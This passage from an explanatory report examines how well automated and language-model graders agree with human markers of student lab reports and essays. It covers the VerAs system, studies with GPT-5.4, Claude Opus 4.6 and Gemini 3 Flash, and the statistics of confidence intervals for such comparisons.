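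Labelling the sentences would have been hard for people too. Atil and a coworker independently picked the relevant sentences for each dimension in 20 reports, ten from each assignment, and could see the human scores. Their agreement, measured with a version of Krippendorff's alpha for comparing sets, was 0.54 on the pendulum reports and 0.43 on the Newton reports. They chose 3.4 sentences on average, but the average ranged from 1.3 to 8.4 depending on the person and dimension. Atil and colleagues partly blame long sentences in which only one clause is relevant. They tried passing on 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 or 25 sentences and got the best results with three. That is close to the human average but must be too few for some dimensions.

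To make up for sentences that the verifier misses, the grader also receives the whole report. It produces one embedding for the dimension, one for the report and one for the three sentences, and joins them together. A final layer converts the joined embeddings into six probabilities, one for each score from 0 to 5:

P = softmax(f[q, r, t])

where q, r and t are the embeddings of the dimension, the report and the top three sentences, f is the final layer, and softmax is a function that rescales six numbers so that they are positive and add up to 1.

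The training loss takes account of the order of the scores. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for sorting texts into categories, depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Atil and colleagues used ordinal log loss instead:

loss = −Σ log(1 − pᵢ) × |y − i|^α

Here y is the human score, pᵢ is the probability of score i, and α is a setting that controls how steeply the penalty grows with distance. If the rater gave a 4 and the grader assigns a probability of 0.6 to 4 and 0.4 to 3, the loss is 0.51 with α set to 1. If the 0.4 is on 0 instead of 3, the loss is four times as large, 2.04, because 0 is four points away from the human score. Cross-entropy would be 0.51 in both cases.

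A single grader scores all 15 dimensions, so each pair of a report and a dimension is one training example. The 1,666 reports give 12,460 examples.

### Agreement on total scores

Atil and colleagues compared VerAs with three other models trained on the same reports. R²BERT is an essay scorer that predicts the total score without using the rubric. FiD-KD is a question-answering system that treats each rubric dimension as a question about the report. VerAs-SEP is a variant of VerAs with a separate final layer for each dimension.

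| | Mean squared error, total | Alpha, total | Weighted accuracy, total | Average alpha, pendulum dimensions | Average alpha, Newton dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerAs | 19.11 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| VerAs-SEP | 23.27 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| R²BERT | 27.05 | 0.68 | 0.89 | – | – |
| FiD-KD | 27.46 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

VerAs predicted total scores best on every measure, though the test had only 208 reports. Its mean squared error of 19.11 means a typical total was off by about 4.4 points out of 35 or 40. According to Passonneau and colleagues, the human totals had a standard deviation of about 6 points on each assignment, so a program that gave every report the average total for its assignment would have a mean squared error of roughly 38. VerAs removed about half of that error, while R²BERT and FiD-KD removed less than a third. The testing industry's 0.70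 threshold also corresponds to explaining about half of the variance. The alpha of 0.77 has no human benchmark, because the raters' published agreement covers the scores within each report and not the totals.

Weighted accuracy barely separates the models. It is 1 minus the error as a share of the largest possible error, averaged over reports, so the 0.91 for VerAs means an average error of a little over 3 points. Very large errors are rare for any program because most totals lie well inside the 35- or 40-point scale. If the totals were roughly bell-shaped, a program that gave every report the average score would miss by about 13% of the maximum, for a weighted accuracy of about 0.87, only about 0.04 below VerAs. Atil and colleagues also note that weighted accuracy is uniformly high because the scores are so skewed.

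Errors on single dimensions can also cancel out in the total. Suppose a rater gives a pendulum report 5, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4 and 1 on the seven dimensions, and a program gives it 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2. Both totals are 22, although the program matched the rater on only one dimension and scored three a point higher and three a point lower.

The total scores are not enough to work out how much VerAs's errors on different dimensions cancelled out. If those errors were independent, a mean squared error of 19.11 on the total would correspond to a typical miss of about 1.6 points on each dimension, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 5. If VerAs was equally harsh or equally generous on every dimension of a given report, the typical miss would be only about 0.6. The real errors probably fall between these cases. Adding up dimensions tends to improve agreement because students who do well on one dimension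 often do well on others, so real differences between students accumulate in the total while independent errors partly cancel.

### What the dimension averages measure

For single dimensions, Atil and colleagues report an average Spearman correlation of 0.52 for the pendulum and 0.60 for Newton's law, and an average alpha of 0.46 and 0.54. They describe averaging the correlations over reports, which most naturally means the same calculation as for the human raters. That calculation compares VerAs's seven scores for each pendulum report with the rater's seven, then averages the results over the 102 test reports. The caption of the results table mentions averages across dimensions, which leaves some doubt. But the standard deviations for VerAs are large, between 0.30 and 0.36, as one would expect if each correlation rests on seven or eight pairs of scores.

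If that reading is correct, the averages measure something quite different from the alpha on totals. Some dimensions are easy for nearly everyone and others are hard, and a program can learn this without processing a report's text. Suppose a program gives every report 5, 3, 2 and 0 on a rubric's four dimensions. If a rater gives one student 5, 3, 1 and 0, the Spearman correlation within that report is 1. If the rater gives another student 4, 2, 3 and 0, it is 0.8. The average is high, at 0.9, but the program's scores cannot distinguish between students because every student gets the same total of 10.

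VerAs's agreement on dimensions, 0.46 for the pendulum and 0.54 for Newton's law, should therefore be compared with the human raters' within-report alphas, not with its 0.77 on totals. The human alphas are 0.61 and 0.60, so VerAs is about 0.15 lower on the pendulum and about 0.06 lower on Newton's law. This comparison is rough because the human figures come from four raters on 65 pendulum and 81 Newton reports, while VerAs was compared with one rater at a time on other reports.

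The systems also rank differently on individual dimensions than on totals. VerAs-SEP was clearly worse than VerAs on totals but better on the pendulum dimensions and level with it on the Newton dimensions. FiD-KD was the worst on totals but tied with VerAs on the pendulum dimensions. VerAs-SEP's result may arise because a separate final layer makes it easier to learn the usual score for each dimension, which would raise the within-report figures even if the network assessed the reports no better. To know whether VerAs can distinguish students who discuss experimental error well from those who do not, a teacher would need the agreement on that dimension across all students. Atil and colleagues do not report this, but they do report how often the verifier was right about whether a report deserved any credit on each dimension.

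### The enhanced equation in the Newton report

Across all dimensions, the verifier's accuracy was 0.92 on the pendulum reports and 0.81 on the Newton reports. Both figures equal the majority-class baseline. Most students earn at least one point on most dimensions, so always predicting "some credit" is usually right. On dimensions 2 to 5 of the Newton rubric, the verifier was less accurate than the baseline.

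Its worst result was on dimension 6 of the Newton rubric. Dimension 5 asks for the equation for a system accelerated by a single force, and dimension 6 asks for an "enhanced" equation for more than one force:

a = F/m + F_ext/m

where a is the acceleration, F the applied force, F_ext the extra force and m the mass of the system. The student earns one point for this equation and one for a matching equation fitted to the experimental data. A third point is for discussing how well the fitted equation supports the theory, and the last two are for explaining how the extra force shows up in the fitted numbers. For example, tilting the air track, a rail on which a cart glides with very little friction, changes the sign and size of one of the fitted constants.

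Atil and colleagues give four figures for the verifier on this dimension:

- The majority-class baseline was 0.56.
- Accuracy was 0.61.
- Precision was 1.00. Precision is the share of reports credited by the verifier that the raters had also credited.
- Recall was 0.13. Recall is the share of reports credited by the raters that the verifier also credited.

The test set had 106 reports, so a baseline of 0.56 means that 59 had a human score of 0 and 47 earned credit. A recall of 0.13 means that the verifier credited about 6 of the 47, and perfect precision means that it credited none of the 59.

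| | Verifier: some credit | Verifier: no credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score 1 to 5 | 6 | 41 | 47 |
| Human score 0 | 0 | 59 | 59 |

The accuracy is (6 + 59) / 106 = 0.61, as published. The verifier beats the baseline only because of those six reports. VerAs would give 0 to the other 41 students whose work a trained rater thought worth at least a point. This barely changes the totals, since a student who deserved a 1 or a 2 loses only that much out of 40, but it makes the score nearly useless for assessing whether students can handle more than one force.

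One possible reason is that only about a third of the human ratings on this dimension were above 0, so the verifier had few examples of success to learn from. Another is that the headings of dimensions 5 and 6 are nearly identical apart from the number of forces, and a similarity score may not pick up such a small difference. Atil and colleagues point to difficulty, since on the Newton report the verifier tended to be more accurate on dimensions where the average human score was higher (Pearson correlation 0.96). But the Spearman correlation was only 0.78, which suggests that one extreme dimension, probably this one, accounts for much of the pattern. They found no such relation on the pendulum report.

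When the verifier made a mistake, it nearly always denied credit to a report that had earned it, and dimension 6 is an extreme case. Its precision was at least 0.96 on all 15 dimensions, so it almost never credited a report that deserved nothing. On dimension 4 of the Newton rubric, which asks students to discuss another group's findings, the published figures imply that it missed about 25 of the 90 reports that had earned credit. Training gave extra weight to rare outcomes, which may have contributed, because a score of 0 is the rare outcome on most dimensions.

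### Studies since VerAs

VerAs needs human scores to retrain it for each new assignment, and these take a long time to produce. At the raters' average of six and a half minutes per report, scoring every report for the two assignments once takes more than 200 hours. Atil and colleagues suggested using large language models to avoid this work, and most later research on student reports has tried language models in some form.

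Fussell, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Large Language Models for supervised analysis of students' lab notes*, trained BERT and the larger language model LLaMA on labelled sentences from students' typed lab notes to identify which skills the students were using. They compared these models with a simple word-counting method and a language model that saw only a few examples. The models that needed more computing power often did better, but not always. All of them found similar trends in the students' skills, though their estimates of how common a skill was sometimes differed by more than the margins of uncertainty. Models like these can describe a whole class reasonably well without scoring each student reliably.

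The closest recent counterpart to the VerAs test used a general language model without training it on scored reports. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for feedback and evaluation in experimental physics*, Abreu, Suárez and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the 10-point rubric that instructors use in a Uruguayan engineering school. The model scored 57 reports on an experiment that measures reaction time by how far a ruler falls before a student catches it. The Spearman correlation between the model's totals and the instructors' was 0.38. The model's average score was 7.91 and the instructors' was 8.63, and their scores for the same report differed by an average of 1.01 points.

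The model was harsher overall, and Abreu and colleagues found that small differences on separate rubric items added up to appreciable differences in the final scores. Two physics teachers checked the model's comments against the reports and judged 81% to 89% of them, depending on the item, to be correct and supported by evidence. A grader can therefore make mostly sensible comments and still rank students quite differently from their instructors.

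Converting the reports to plain text before the model received them caused some of the wrong comments. In one report the conversion lost a square root sign, and the model criticised the student for a formula they had not written. Of the model's comments, 10% were invalid on data analysis and 11% on conclusions, but none were invalid on objectives, which students state in ordinary sentences. Most of the invalid comments on conclusions did not indicate that anything was missing. When the researchers asked the model in conversation about a particular equation or figure, it could take the missing evidence into account.

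The instructors' grading may also explain part of the low correlation. Their grades were bunched near the top of the scale, which makes any ranking unstable, and there was no second human score to check each official grade against. In the American physics course, the teaching assistants' grades correlated with those of trained raters at 0.32 and 0.19, no better than GPT-5.4's correlation with the instructors' grades here. It is therefore unclear how much of the disagreement in Uruguay came from the model's errors.

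Abreu, Stari and Martí (2026) turned these results into advice for teachers in a follow-up, *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports*. They consider the objectives the safest item to leave to a model. They want teachers to check calculations, units, graphs and uncertainties themselves, and to treat the model's overall assessment only as a guide. They also recommend that students type their equations instead of pasting them as images, and that the prompt tell the model to cite evidence for each score and report anything it cannot read.

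In *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models*, Kafle, Vykopal and Švábenský (2027) tested models small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. The models scored short reports that 35 teams of Czech students wrote during a simulated phishing attack, in which fake emails lured university staff into giving away their passwords. The best small model matched the instructors on 34 of the 35 reports (97%) when judging whether the team had reported shutting down the fake website. When awarding 0, 1 or 2 points for whether an advisory had all the required sections with meaningful content, no small model matched the instructors on more than 55% of reports, and one matched them on only 11. A much larger model matched them on 40%.

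The study's headline accuracy of "up to 97%" comes from the best model on the easiest criterion. Kafle and colleagues also give no majority-class baseline. If nearly every team mentioned shutting down the website, a program that always awarded the point would have done about as well. Similarly, VerAs's verifier did no better overall than a program that always gave some credit.

Agreement on average can also hide errors that affect particular students. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) tested trained models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini on short physics explanations, with the two GPT models scoring each answer ten times. It found that AI scoring systematically underestimated how well students with weaker language skills understood the concepts.

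## How certain are the reported figures?

Most of the agreement figures for lab reports come from small samples: 208 reports for VerAs, 57 for GPT-5.4 in Uruguay and 35 for the small models in the Czech Republic. A different sample of students would have given somewhat different figures, and a confidence interval estimates how much they would vary. If researchers repeated a study many times with fresh samples and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true figure.

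### What might have been different

A grader's accuracy can change with the students, the assignment and the human rater, and a language model's accuracy can also change from one run to the next. The interval around a reported figure reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. A teacher choosing a tool mostly needs to know how accurate it will be with future students and assignments, but repeating a run is much easier than finding new students.

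Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows with simulated data how far apart these can be. Three models score 120 short texts by English learners under four wordings of the same rubric, five times each. The five runs of any one model and wording agree almost perfectly, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. Kishore then splits the variance of the scores by source and calculates the share that would carry over to another acceptable model and wording:

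1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

The 1.089 comes from differences between the texts. Of the error terms, 0.052 arises because wordings rank the texts differently, 0.154 because models do, and 0.072 because particular combinations of wording and model do. The last term, 0.108, is variation between runs, the only error that repeated runs can reveal. Averaging five runs raises the texts' share of the variance from 0.74 to 0.78, while averaging four scores, from two models with two wordings each, raises it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances for the simulation to illustrate the arithmetic, and they are not estimates for real models.

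*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar gap in real data on AI safety and political ideology. The usual standard errors, which determine the width of an interval, were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that also accounted for the choice of model and prompt wording. Collecting more texts makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around a figure that still depends on one model and one prompt.

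Variation between assignments is harder to estimate because most studies include very few of them. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its writing tasks as a sample from a larger set of possible tasks. This is appropriate if the results are to apply to next year's test, but a handful of tasks gives a very rough estimate. Kishore's simulation, with only three models, estimates the variance in harshness between them at 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The VerAs results come from only two lab assignments, so they are an even weaker basis for predicting results on a third.

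### The bootstrap

Statistics such as QWK have no simple formula for an interval, so researchers often use the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the one they have. For Grader A, which matched the human score on seven of the ten essays in the earlier example, it works like this:

1. Draw ten essays at random from the ten, putting each one back before the next draw. Some essays come up two or three times, and on average about a third do not come up at all.
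2. Calculate the statistic, here exact agreement, on the drawn essays.
3. Repeat the first two steps, typically 1,000 times or more.
4. Sort the results and find the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The interval for Grader A runs from 40% to 100%. For Grader B, which matched on six essays, it runs from 30% to 90%. Ten essays are far too few to rank the two. The bootstrap also cannot add kinds of essay that the sample lacks. If none of the ten students wrote off topic, no draw will include an off-topic essay.

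Resampling has to copy the way the original sample was collected. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested whether the confidence values of seven language models predicted which of their grades on science answers were right. Because students had often answered several questions, the researchers resampled whole students, keeping each student's answers together, and repeated this 1,000 times.

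Keeping the answers together matters because one student's results tend to resemble each other. If a grader misreads a terse style, it will probably do so on every question that a terse student answers. Suppose 100 students each receive scores on seven dimensions, and the correlation between any two of a student's results (right or wrong) is 0.3. The variance of the overall accuracy is then larger than for 700 unrelated scores by a factor of

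1 + (7 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.8

so the 700 scores are worth only 250 independent ones, and the correct interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the naive one. In Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, the correction tripled the standard error on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

Correct bootstrap intervals can still be reported misleadingly. Al Mandhari, Pham Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompting for Arabic Essay Proficiency*, resampled essays from a set of 195 and found wide intervals for many dimensions. Their abstract gives the best model's result as "QWK = 0.28 and CI = 0.41", but 0.41 is only the upper end of an interval for the mechanics dimension. A reader skimming the abstract could easily mistake it for a score the model achieved.

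### An interval of one percentage point from 99 essays

Atil and colleagues also tested the verifier from VerAs on middle-school essays about the physics of roller coasters. It had to decide whether each essay stated each of six main ideas. For the first idea, its accuracy on 99 essays was 0.68, with a reported interval of 0.68 to 0.69.

One essay out of 99 is worth about 0.01, so the printed interval is about as wide as a single essay. The standard formula for a proportion gives

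0.68 ± 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 99) = 0.68 ± 0.09

or roughly 0.59 to 0.77. Even allowing for rounding, an interval as narrow as the printed one would need more than 8,000 essays. Whatever it expresses, it can't be the uncertainty from sampling students.

Atil and colleagues do not explain how they calculated their confidence intervals. They label the intervals for the lab-report totals "95% bootstrapped" and those for the essays only as confidence intervals, and they don't report how many draws they made or what they resampled. They may have calculated an interval for the average of all the bootstrap results instead of using the percentiles of those results. An interval for the average shrinks as the number of draws increases, however few essays there are. This is a guess, but it would explain why all the printed intervals are so narrow.

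The narrow intervals make small differences look conclusive. On the first idea, VerAs scores 0.68, the question-answering system FiD-KD scores 0.67, and PyrEval, a tool that matches an essay's content against reference essays, scores 0.65. The printed intervals do not overlap, even though these scores correspond to 67, 66 and 64 essays scored correctly.

The same problem affects the lab reports. VerAs's mean squared error on total scores is 19.11, with a printed interval of 19.09 to 19.13. If its errors are roughly bell-shaped, 208 reports give an interval of about 15 to 23. When Atil and colleagues replaced the verifier's choice of sentences with three random ones, the error was 19.24. That difference of 0.13 is much smaller than the real uncertainty, so the squared errors are no evidence that choosing the sentences helps. The alphas, 0.77 against 0.69, are better evidence, but their printed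 intervals have zero width.

### Ten runs on the same 35 reports

Kafle and colleagues had each model score every report ten times and calculated 95% intervals for overall accuracy from those runs. They reasonably concluded from the narrow intervals that accuracy was consistent across runs. But all ten runs used the same 35 reports, so the intervals don't show how accurate the models would be on reports from next year's teams.

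The accuracies for single criteria come from one run and are reported without confidence intervals. Gemma 3, one of the small models, matched the instructors on 24 of 35 teams when judging whether a summary covered the incident reports the team had received. The 95% Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the simple formula for small samples, runs from 0.52 to 0.81, so the model may agree with instructors anywhere from barely more than half the time to about four times in five.

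The headline accuracy of 97% (34 of 35 teams) has a Wilson interval of 85% to 99%. The simple formula would put the upper end above 100%. Even the Wilson interval is probably too optimistic, because the best of many noisy results tends to be partly luck.

It may be tempting to count ten runs on 35 reports as 350 observations, which would shrink the interval for Gemma 3 from about ±0.15 to ±0.05. Miller warns against this, since repeated answers to the same question are not independent. His analysis separates the two sources of variance:

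variance of the average = (variance between texts + run-to-run variance / K) / n

where n is the number of texts and K the number of runs on each. More runs reduce only the second term, which is often small already. When Corsi and colleagues had three models re-mark 165 university assignments five times, the intraclass correlation between runs was 0.968 to 0.999. The models were making nearly the same mistakes each time. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a test of 12 language models on Brazilian and American essays, likewise found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate.

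### Comparing two graders

Two graders usually score the same essays, so a comparison should account for how often they differ, which their accuracies alone don't show. Suppose Grader C is right on 82 of 100 essays and Grader D on 74. If they differ on 10 essays and C is right on nine of those, the interval for the 8-point gap is about 2 to 14 points, and C is probably better. If they differ on 30 and C is right on 19, the interval is about −3 to 19, and D could be better.

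A paired bootstrap does the same job for QWK. It draws a set of essays, calculates both graders' QWK on that set, subtracts one from the other, and repeats. Corsi and colleagues used it to ask whether a weighted average of three models' marks was better than the best single model at each university:

| University | Assignments | Difference in QWK | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | −0.002 | −0.062 to 0.074 |
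| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | +0.010 | −0.041 to 0.055 |
| Nottingham | 138 | +0.011 | −0.043 to 0.072 |

All three intervals include zero, so the data do not show that averaging helps. They don't rule out a benefit either, because a gain of 0.05 is consistent with the results at all three universities. Correcting Claude Opus 4.6's harsh marking was simpler and had a clearer effect. Adding 3.9 points to each of its marks raised its QWK across all 608 assignments from 0.393 to 0.459. The interval for that gain was 0.032 to 0.086.

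Detecting a small difference in accuracy between two graders takes a large sample of essays. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates how many test items give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a chosen size. By the standard formula, telling a grader with 80% accuracy from one with 75% takes about 1,100 essays per grader if they score different essays, and fewer if they score the same essays and tend to make the same mistakes.

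### Checking a tool on one class

A school that tries a grader on one class has perhaps 30 essays. The table gives 95% intervals for a grader that matches the teacher on 70% of essays, and for one whose scores correlate with the teacher's at 0.70. Intervals for QWK are about as wide as those for correlation if the grader's and teacher's scores have the same average and spread.

| Essays | Exact agreement of 70% | Width, in points | Correlation of 0.70 |
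|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 52% to 83% | 31 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 50 | 56% to 81% | 25 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 60% to 78% | 18 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 200 | 63% to 76% | 13 | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| 500 | 66% to 74% | 8 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 6 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

Halving the width takes about four times as many essays. The last column also shows that the observed correlation would have to be about 0.85 with 30 essays, or 0.79 with 100, for us to be fairly sure that a grader clears the testing industry's threshold of 0.70.

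These intervals account only for how much the result might vary with a different sample of similar students. If one teacher marked all the essays, the check measures agreement only with that teacher, and if all the essays answer one question, the result may not hold for other questions. A hundred essays from several assignments, marked by two or three people, are therefore a better check than a hundred from a single assignment, even though the formula gives intervals of the same width.

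Small samples are especially risky for choosing between prompts. Corsi and colleagues compared 27 prompts for each model on 27 complete assignments from Cambridge, 32 from Nottingham and 87 from Manchester Metropolitan. The best prompt differed between universities, and the prompt rankings at one university had a median correlation of about zero with those at another. They suspected that noise explained some of this and chose each model's prompt on the combined set instead. A school that tries several prompts on one class and keeps the best one should test it on different essays, because its score on the first set is likely to be too high.

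Thirty essays are more useful for showing whether a tool is harsh or lenient overall than for measuring agreement, because an average is easier to estimate. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to correct most of the correctable error in a model's marks. The check needs repeating when the model version changes, because all five version changes in the study shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

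## How well do language models mark from a rubric alone?

Agreement between zero-shot marking and human scores varies widely across published tests. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 and found QWKs from −0.10 to 0.97. After setting aside values below 0.10 and above 0.90, they put the typical range at 0.30 to 0.80, and correlations covered about the same range. The testing industry's minimum of 0.70 is near the top of that range.

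Some of the spread comes from differences between models. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, and GPT-4 usually agreed better with people. The prompt matters too. In a 2023 study that Li and colleagues cite, Google's Bard had a kappa of −0.10 and ChatGPT had 0.14 when the prompt only described the score levels. Adding example essays, from weak to strong, raised Bard's kappa to 0.32 and ChatGPT's to 0.53. Agreement also tended to be higher on standard public datasets such as ASAP than on smaller sets of classroom essays.

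The studies are hard to compare because they reported their results differently. Forty gave a QWK and 20 gave a correlation. Many gave dozens of figures for different models and prompts, while others published only their best. Li and colleagues therefore did not calculate an average. Their range also represents some kinds of writing better than others, since 55 of the 65 studies tested how well students write in a language and only seven tested their knowledge of a subject.

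### Three models at three universities

Corsi and colleagues varied the model, the prompt and the university to find out whether a good result in one place holds in another. They collected 761 psychology assignments that staff had already marked as part of students' degrees: 133 from Cambridge, 456 from Manchester Metropolitan and 172 from Nottingham. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which in March 2026 were their companies' most capable models that met the project's rules on student data and could handle the volume. They used 153 assignments to choose the prompts and kept the other 608 for the test.

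The table gives the QWK for each model and for the best average of the three models' marks. The last two columns give the root mean squared error for the averaged marks and for a program that gives every assignment its university's average mark.

| University | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Best average of the three | Typical error of that average, in marks | Typical error if all get the average mark |
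|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.493 | 0.484 | 0.609 | 0.616 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Nottingham | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.345 | 0.420 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.282 | 0.345 | 10.5 | 11.2 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge but the lowest at Nottingham and Manchester, where Claude had the highest. The Cambridge results would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a model at either of the other universities. At Nottingham, Gemini had a lower QWK than Claude but the smallest average error, so the choice there also depends on the statistic used.

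Outside Cambridge, the models' marks were only slightly closer to the human marks than the university average was. The results for degree classes were similar. UK universities call a mark of 70 or above a First, the 60s an upper second, the 50s a lower second and the 40s a Third. *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), the University of Cambridge's announcement of the results, reports that AI matched the human degree class for 63% of assignments at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. Always answering "upper second" would have been right for 53% of the test assignments at Cambridge and 36% at Manchester Metropolitan, where it would have been right slightly more often than the models were.

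### The rubric made little difference

Corsi and colleagues built the 27 prompts by combining three versions of each of three ingredients:

- For the criteria, a prompt contained no rubric, a one-line description of each degree class, or the university's full rubric.
- For the expected marks, it contained nothing, the share of assignments in each degree class at that university, or those shares plus a warning that language models tend to crowd marks into the middle.
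- For the method, it asked for a mark directly, told the model to consider each criterion before settling on a mark, or told it to choose a degree class and then a mark within it.

Each model marked the 153 assignments with all 27 prompts. Supplying the full rubric raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks compared with no rubric, and changed Claude's and GPT's by less than 0.1. For the main test, Corsi and colleagues selected the most accurate prompt for each model. Claude's and Gemini's had no rubric, and GPT's had the one-line descriptions instead of the full rubric.

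A model that marks as well without a rubric as with one is presumably relying on a general idea of a good undergraduate essay learned in training, which is to be expected when the prompt includes no anchor papers. Li and colleagues found stronger agreement in studies with detailed rubrics, but those studies also tended to supply example essays, which may explain the difference. Corsi and colleagues tried only one wording of each prompt ingredient. In one exception, Gemini's best prompt for Cambridge included the full rubric, though that result is based on 27 assignments.

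The expected share of marks in each class was more useful. It cut Claude's and Gemini's average errors by about half a mark each but did not improve GPT's accuracy. The warning about crowding the middle did not help any of the models and made Claude slightly less accurate.

### Marks that crowd around 61

All three models compressed the scores. Their average marks were between 59.8 and 62.0, and the spread of their marks was only 46% to 83% of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and university. If human markers put two assignments 10 marks apart, the models put them 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. The averaged marks of the three models had these errors:

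| Human mark | Average machine mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50 to 59 | +2.9 |
| 60 to 64 | −1.7 |
| 65 to 69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

Some of this compression would happen even with a perfect grader. A very high human mark comes partly from good work and partly from a generous marker, so an ideal grader would usually give that essay a little less. If two markers correlate at 0.47 to 0.72, as Laming found for university exams, an ideal grader's marks would have 69% to 85% of the spread of one marker's. A 10-mark gap between human marks would shrink to 4.7 to 7.2 marks. The models' gap of 2.5 to 3 marks is well below that, so marker error explains part of the compression but probably not most of it.

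Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found more extreme compression in 50 first-year bioscience essays, chosen to cover a wide range of marks. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked each essay on seven criteria. According to the study's statistical model, an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the language models, and one with a human mark of 80 would get about 67. Only one academic marked each essay, so some of the human marks at the extremes were probably inaccurate, but marker error can't explain the whole 30-mark difference.

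Compression is hard to remove afterwards. Corsi and colleagues rescaled each model's marks to match the average and spread of the human marks. For Claude, this raised the QWK from 0.393 to 0.491, but the average error also rose, from 7.4 marks to 7.6. Rescaling moves strong essays up towards a First, but it also magnifies the errors on essays the model has ranked in the wrong order. Adding a constant to Claude's marks instead reduced the average error to 6.7. A university would therefore rescale the marks if it wanted the right number of Firsts, but add a constant if it wanted the smallest average error.

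### Why averaging the models did not help

Averaging two human scores cancels some of their error, and averaging language models' scores should do the same if the models' errors are unrelated. For three models with errors of equal size, where ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors, the variance of the averaged error is

σ²(1 + 2ρ) / 3

where σ² is the error variance of one model. With ρ at 0, the typical error falls by 42%. Corsi and colleagues found correlations of 0.90 to 0.93, which predict a fall of only about 3%. That is what happened: the typical error was 9.5 or 9.6 marks for each model and 9.3 for the average. The one benefit was insurance, since the average did nearly as well as the best model at each university without anyone having to know which model that was.

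Corsi and colleagues describe these as errors that the models share. All three models' marks fell on the same side of the human mark for 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. But each error is measured against a single human mark, so if the marker was too generous, all three models will appear too harsh even if their marks are right. Corsi and colleagues removed the effect of the human mark statistically, and correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 remained. Those correlations would also appear if all the models had responded to something real that the marker missed.

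Some of the shared "error" may therefore be good judgement, but the compression probably isn't. Agreement among the models also did not indicate accuracy. They agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the human markers least. A lecturer who checks one model's mark against another's is not getting an independent second opinion.

### Does a check at one university count elsewhere?

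The later paper found that the range of marks explains only a small part of the difference in accuracy between universities. The researchers had suspected it was the reason when the University of Cambridge announced the results in May 2026, because models that crowd their marks around 61 will do well where most of the human marks are in the 60s. The average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and the mix of degree classes accounted for only 0.4 marks of that. Among assignments with human marks in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

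Corsi and colleagues can't tell what caused the rest. The Cambridge work was exam essays, while the Manchester Metropolitan work was coursework, including research reports and case studies. The two universities may also differ in how consistently staff mark. Corsi and colleagues conclude that testing a model in a single setting overstates how ready it is, and that each university needs evidence from its own assignments, renewed whenever the model changes.

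The practical advice is well supported, since the best model and the best prompt both changed from one university to another. Corsi and colleagues' stronger claim, that current models lack a transferable ability to judge student work, is harder to establish. Each assignment had a single moderated mark, so the study can't separate poorer judgement by the models from less consistent marking by staff.

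Corsi and colleagues write that all their study's limitations "counsel more caution about deployment, not less", but some could make the models look worse than they are. The prompts included no scored example essays, which have helped in other studies. Data rules also restricted the choice of models, and volume limits ruled out larger versions of Gemini.

The results also call for caution because the assignments are all in psychology and came from only 125 students, who volunteered and may not be typical of their year groups. The students contributed about six assignments each on average, but the bootstrap resampled assignments rather than students, so the published intervals are probably too narrow.

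### Harsh and lenient models

The three models in Corsi and colleagues' study gave scores 0.8 to 4.2 marks below the human average at each university. Other studies found models too generous. *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (*Assessing Writing*, 2026) compared trained raters with ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 92 argumentative essays by Korean 9th-graders. The AI systems consistently gave higher scores than the human raters, and their scores varied less. The human raters agreed well with each other, as did the AI systems, but agreement between the two groups was only moderate.

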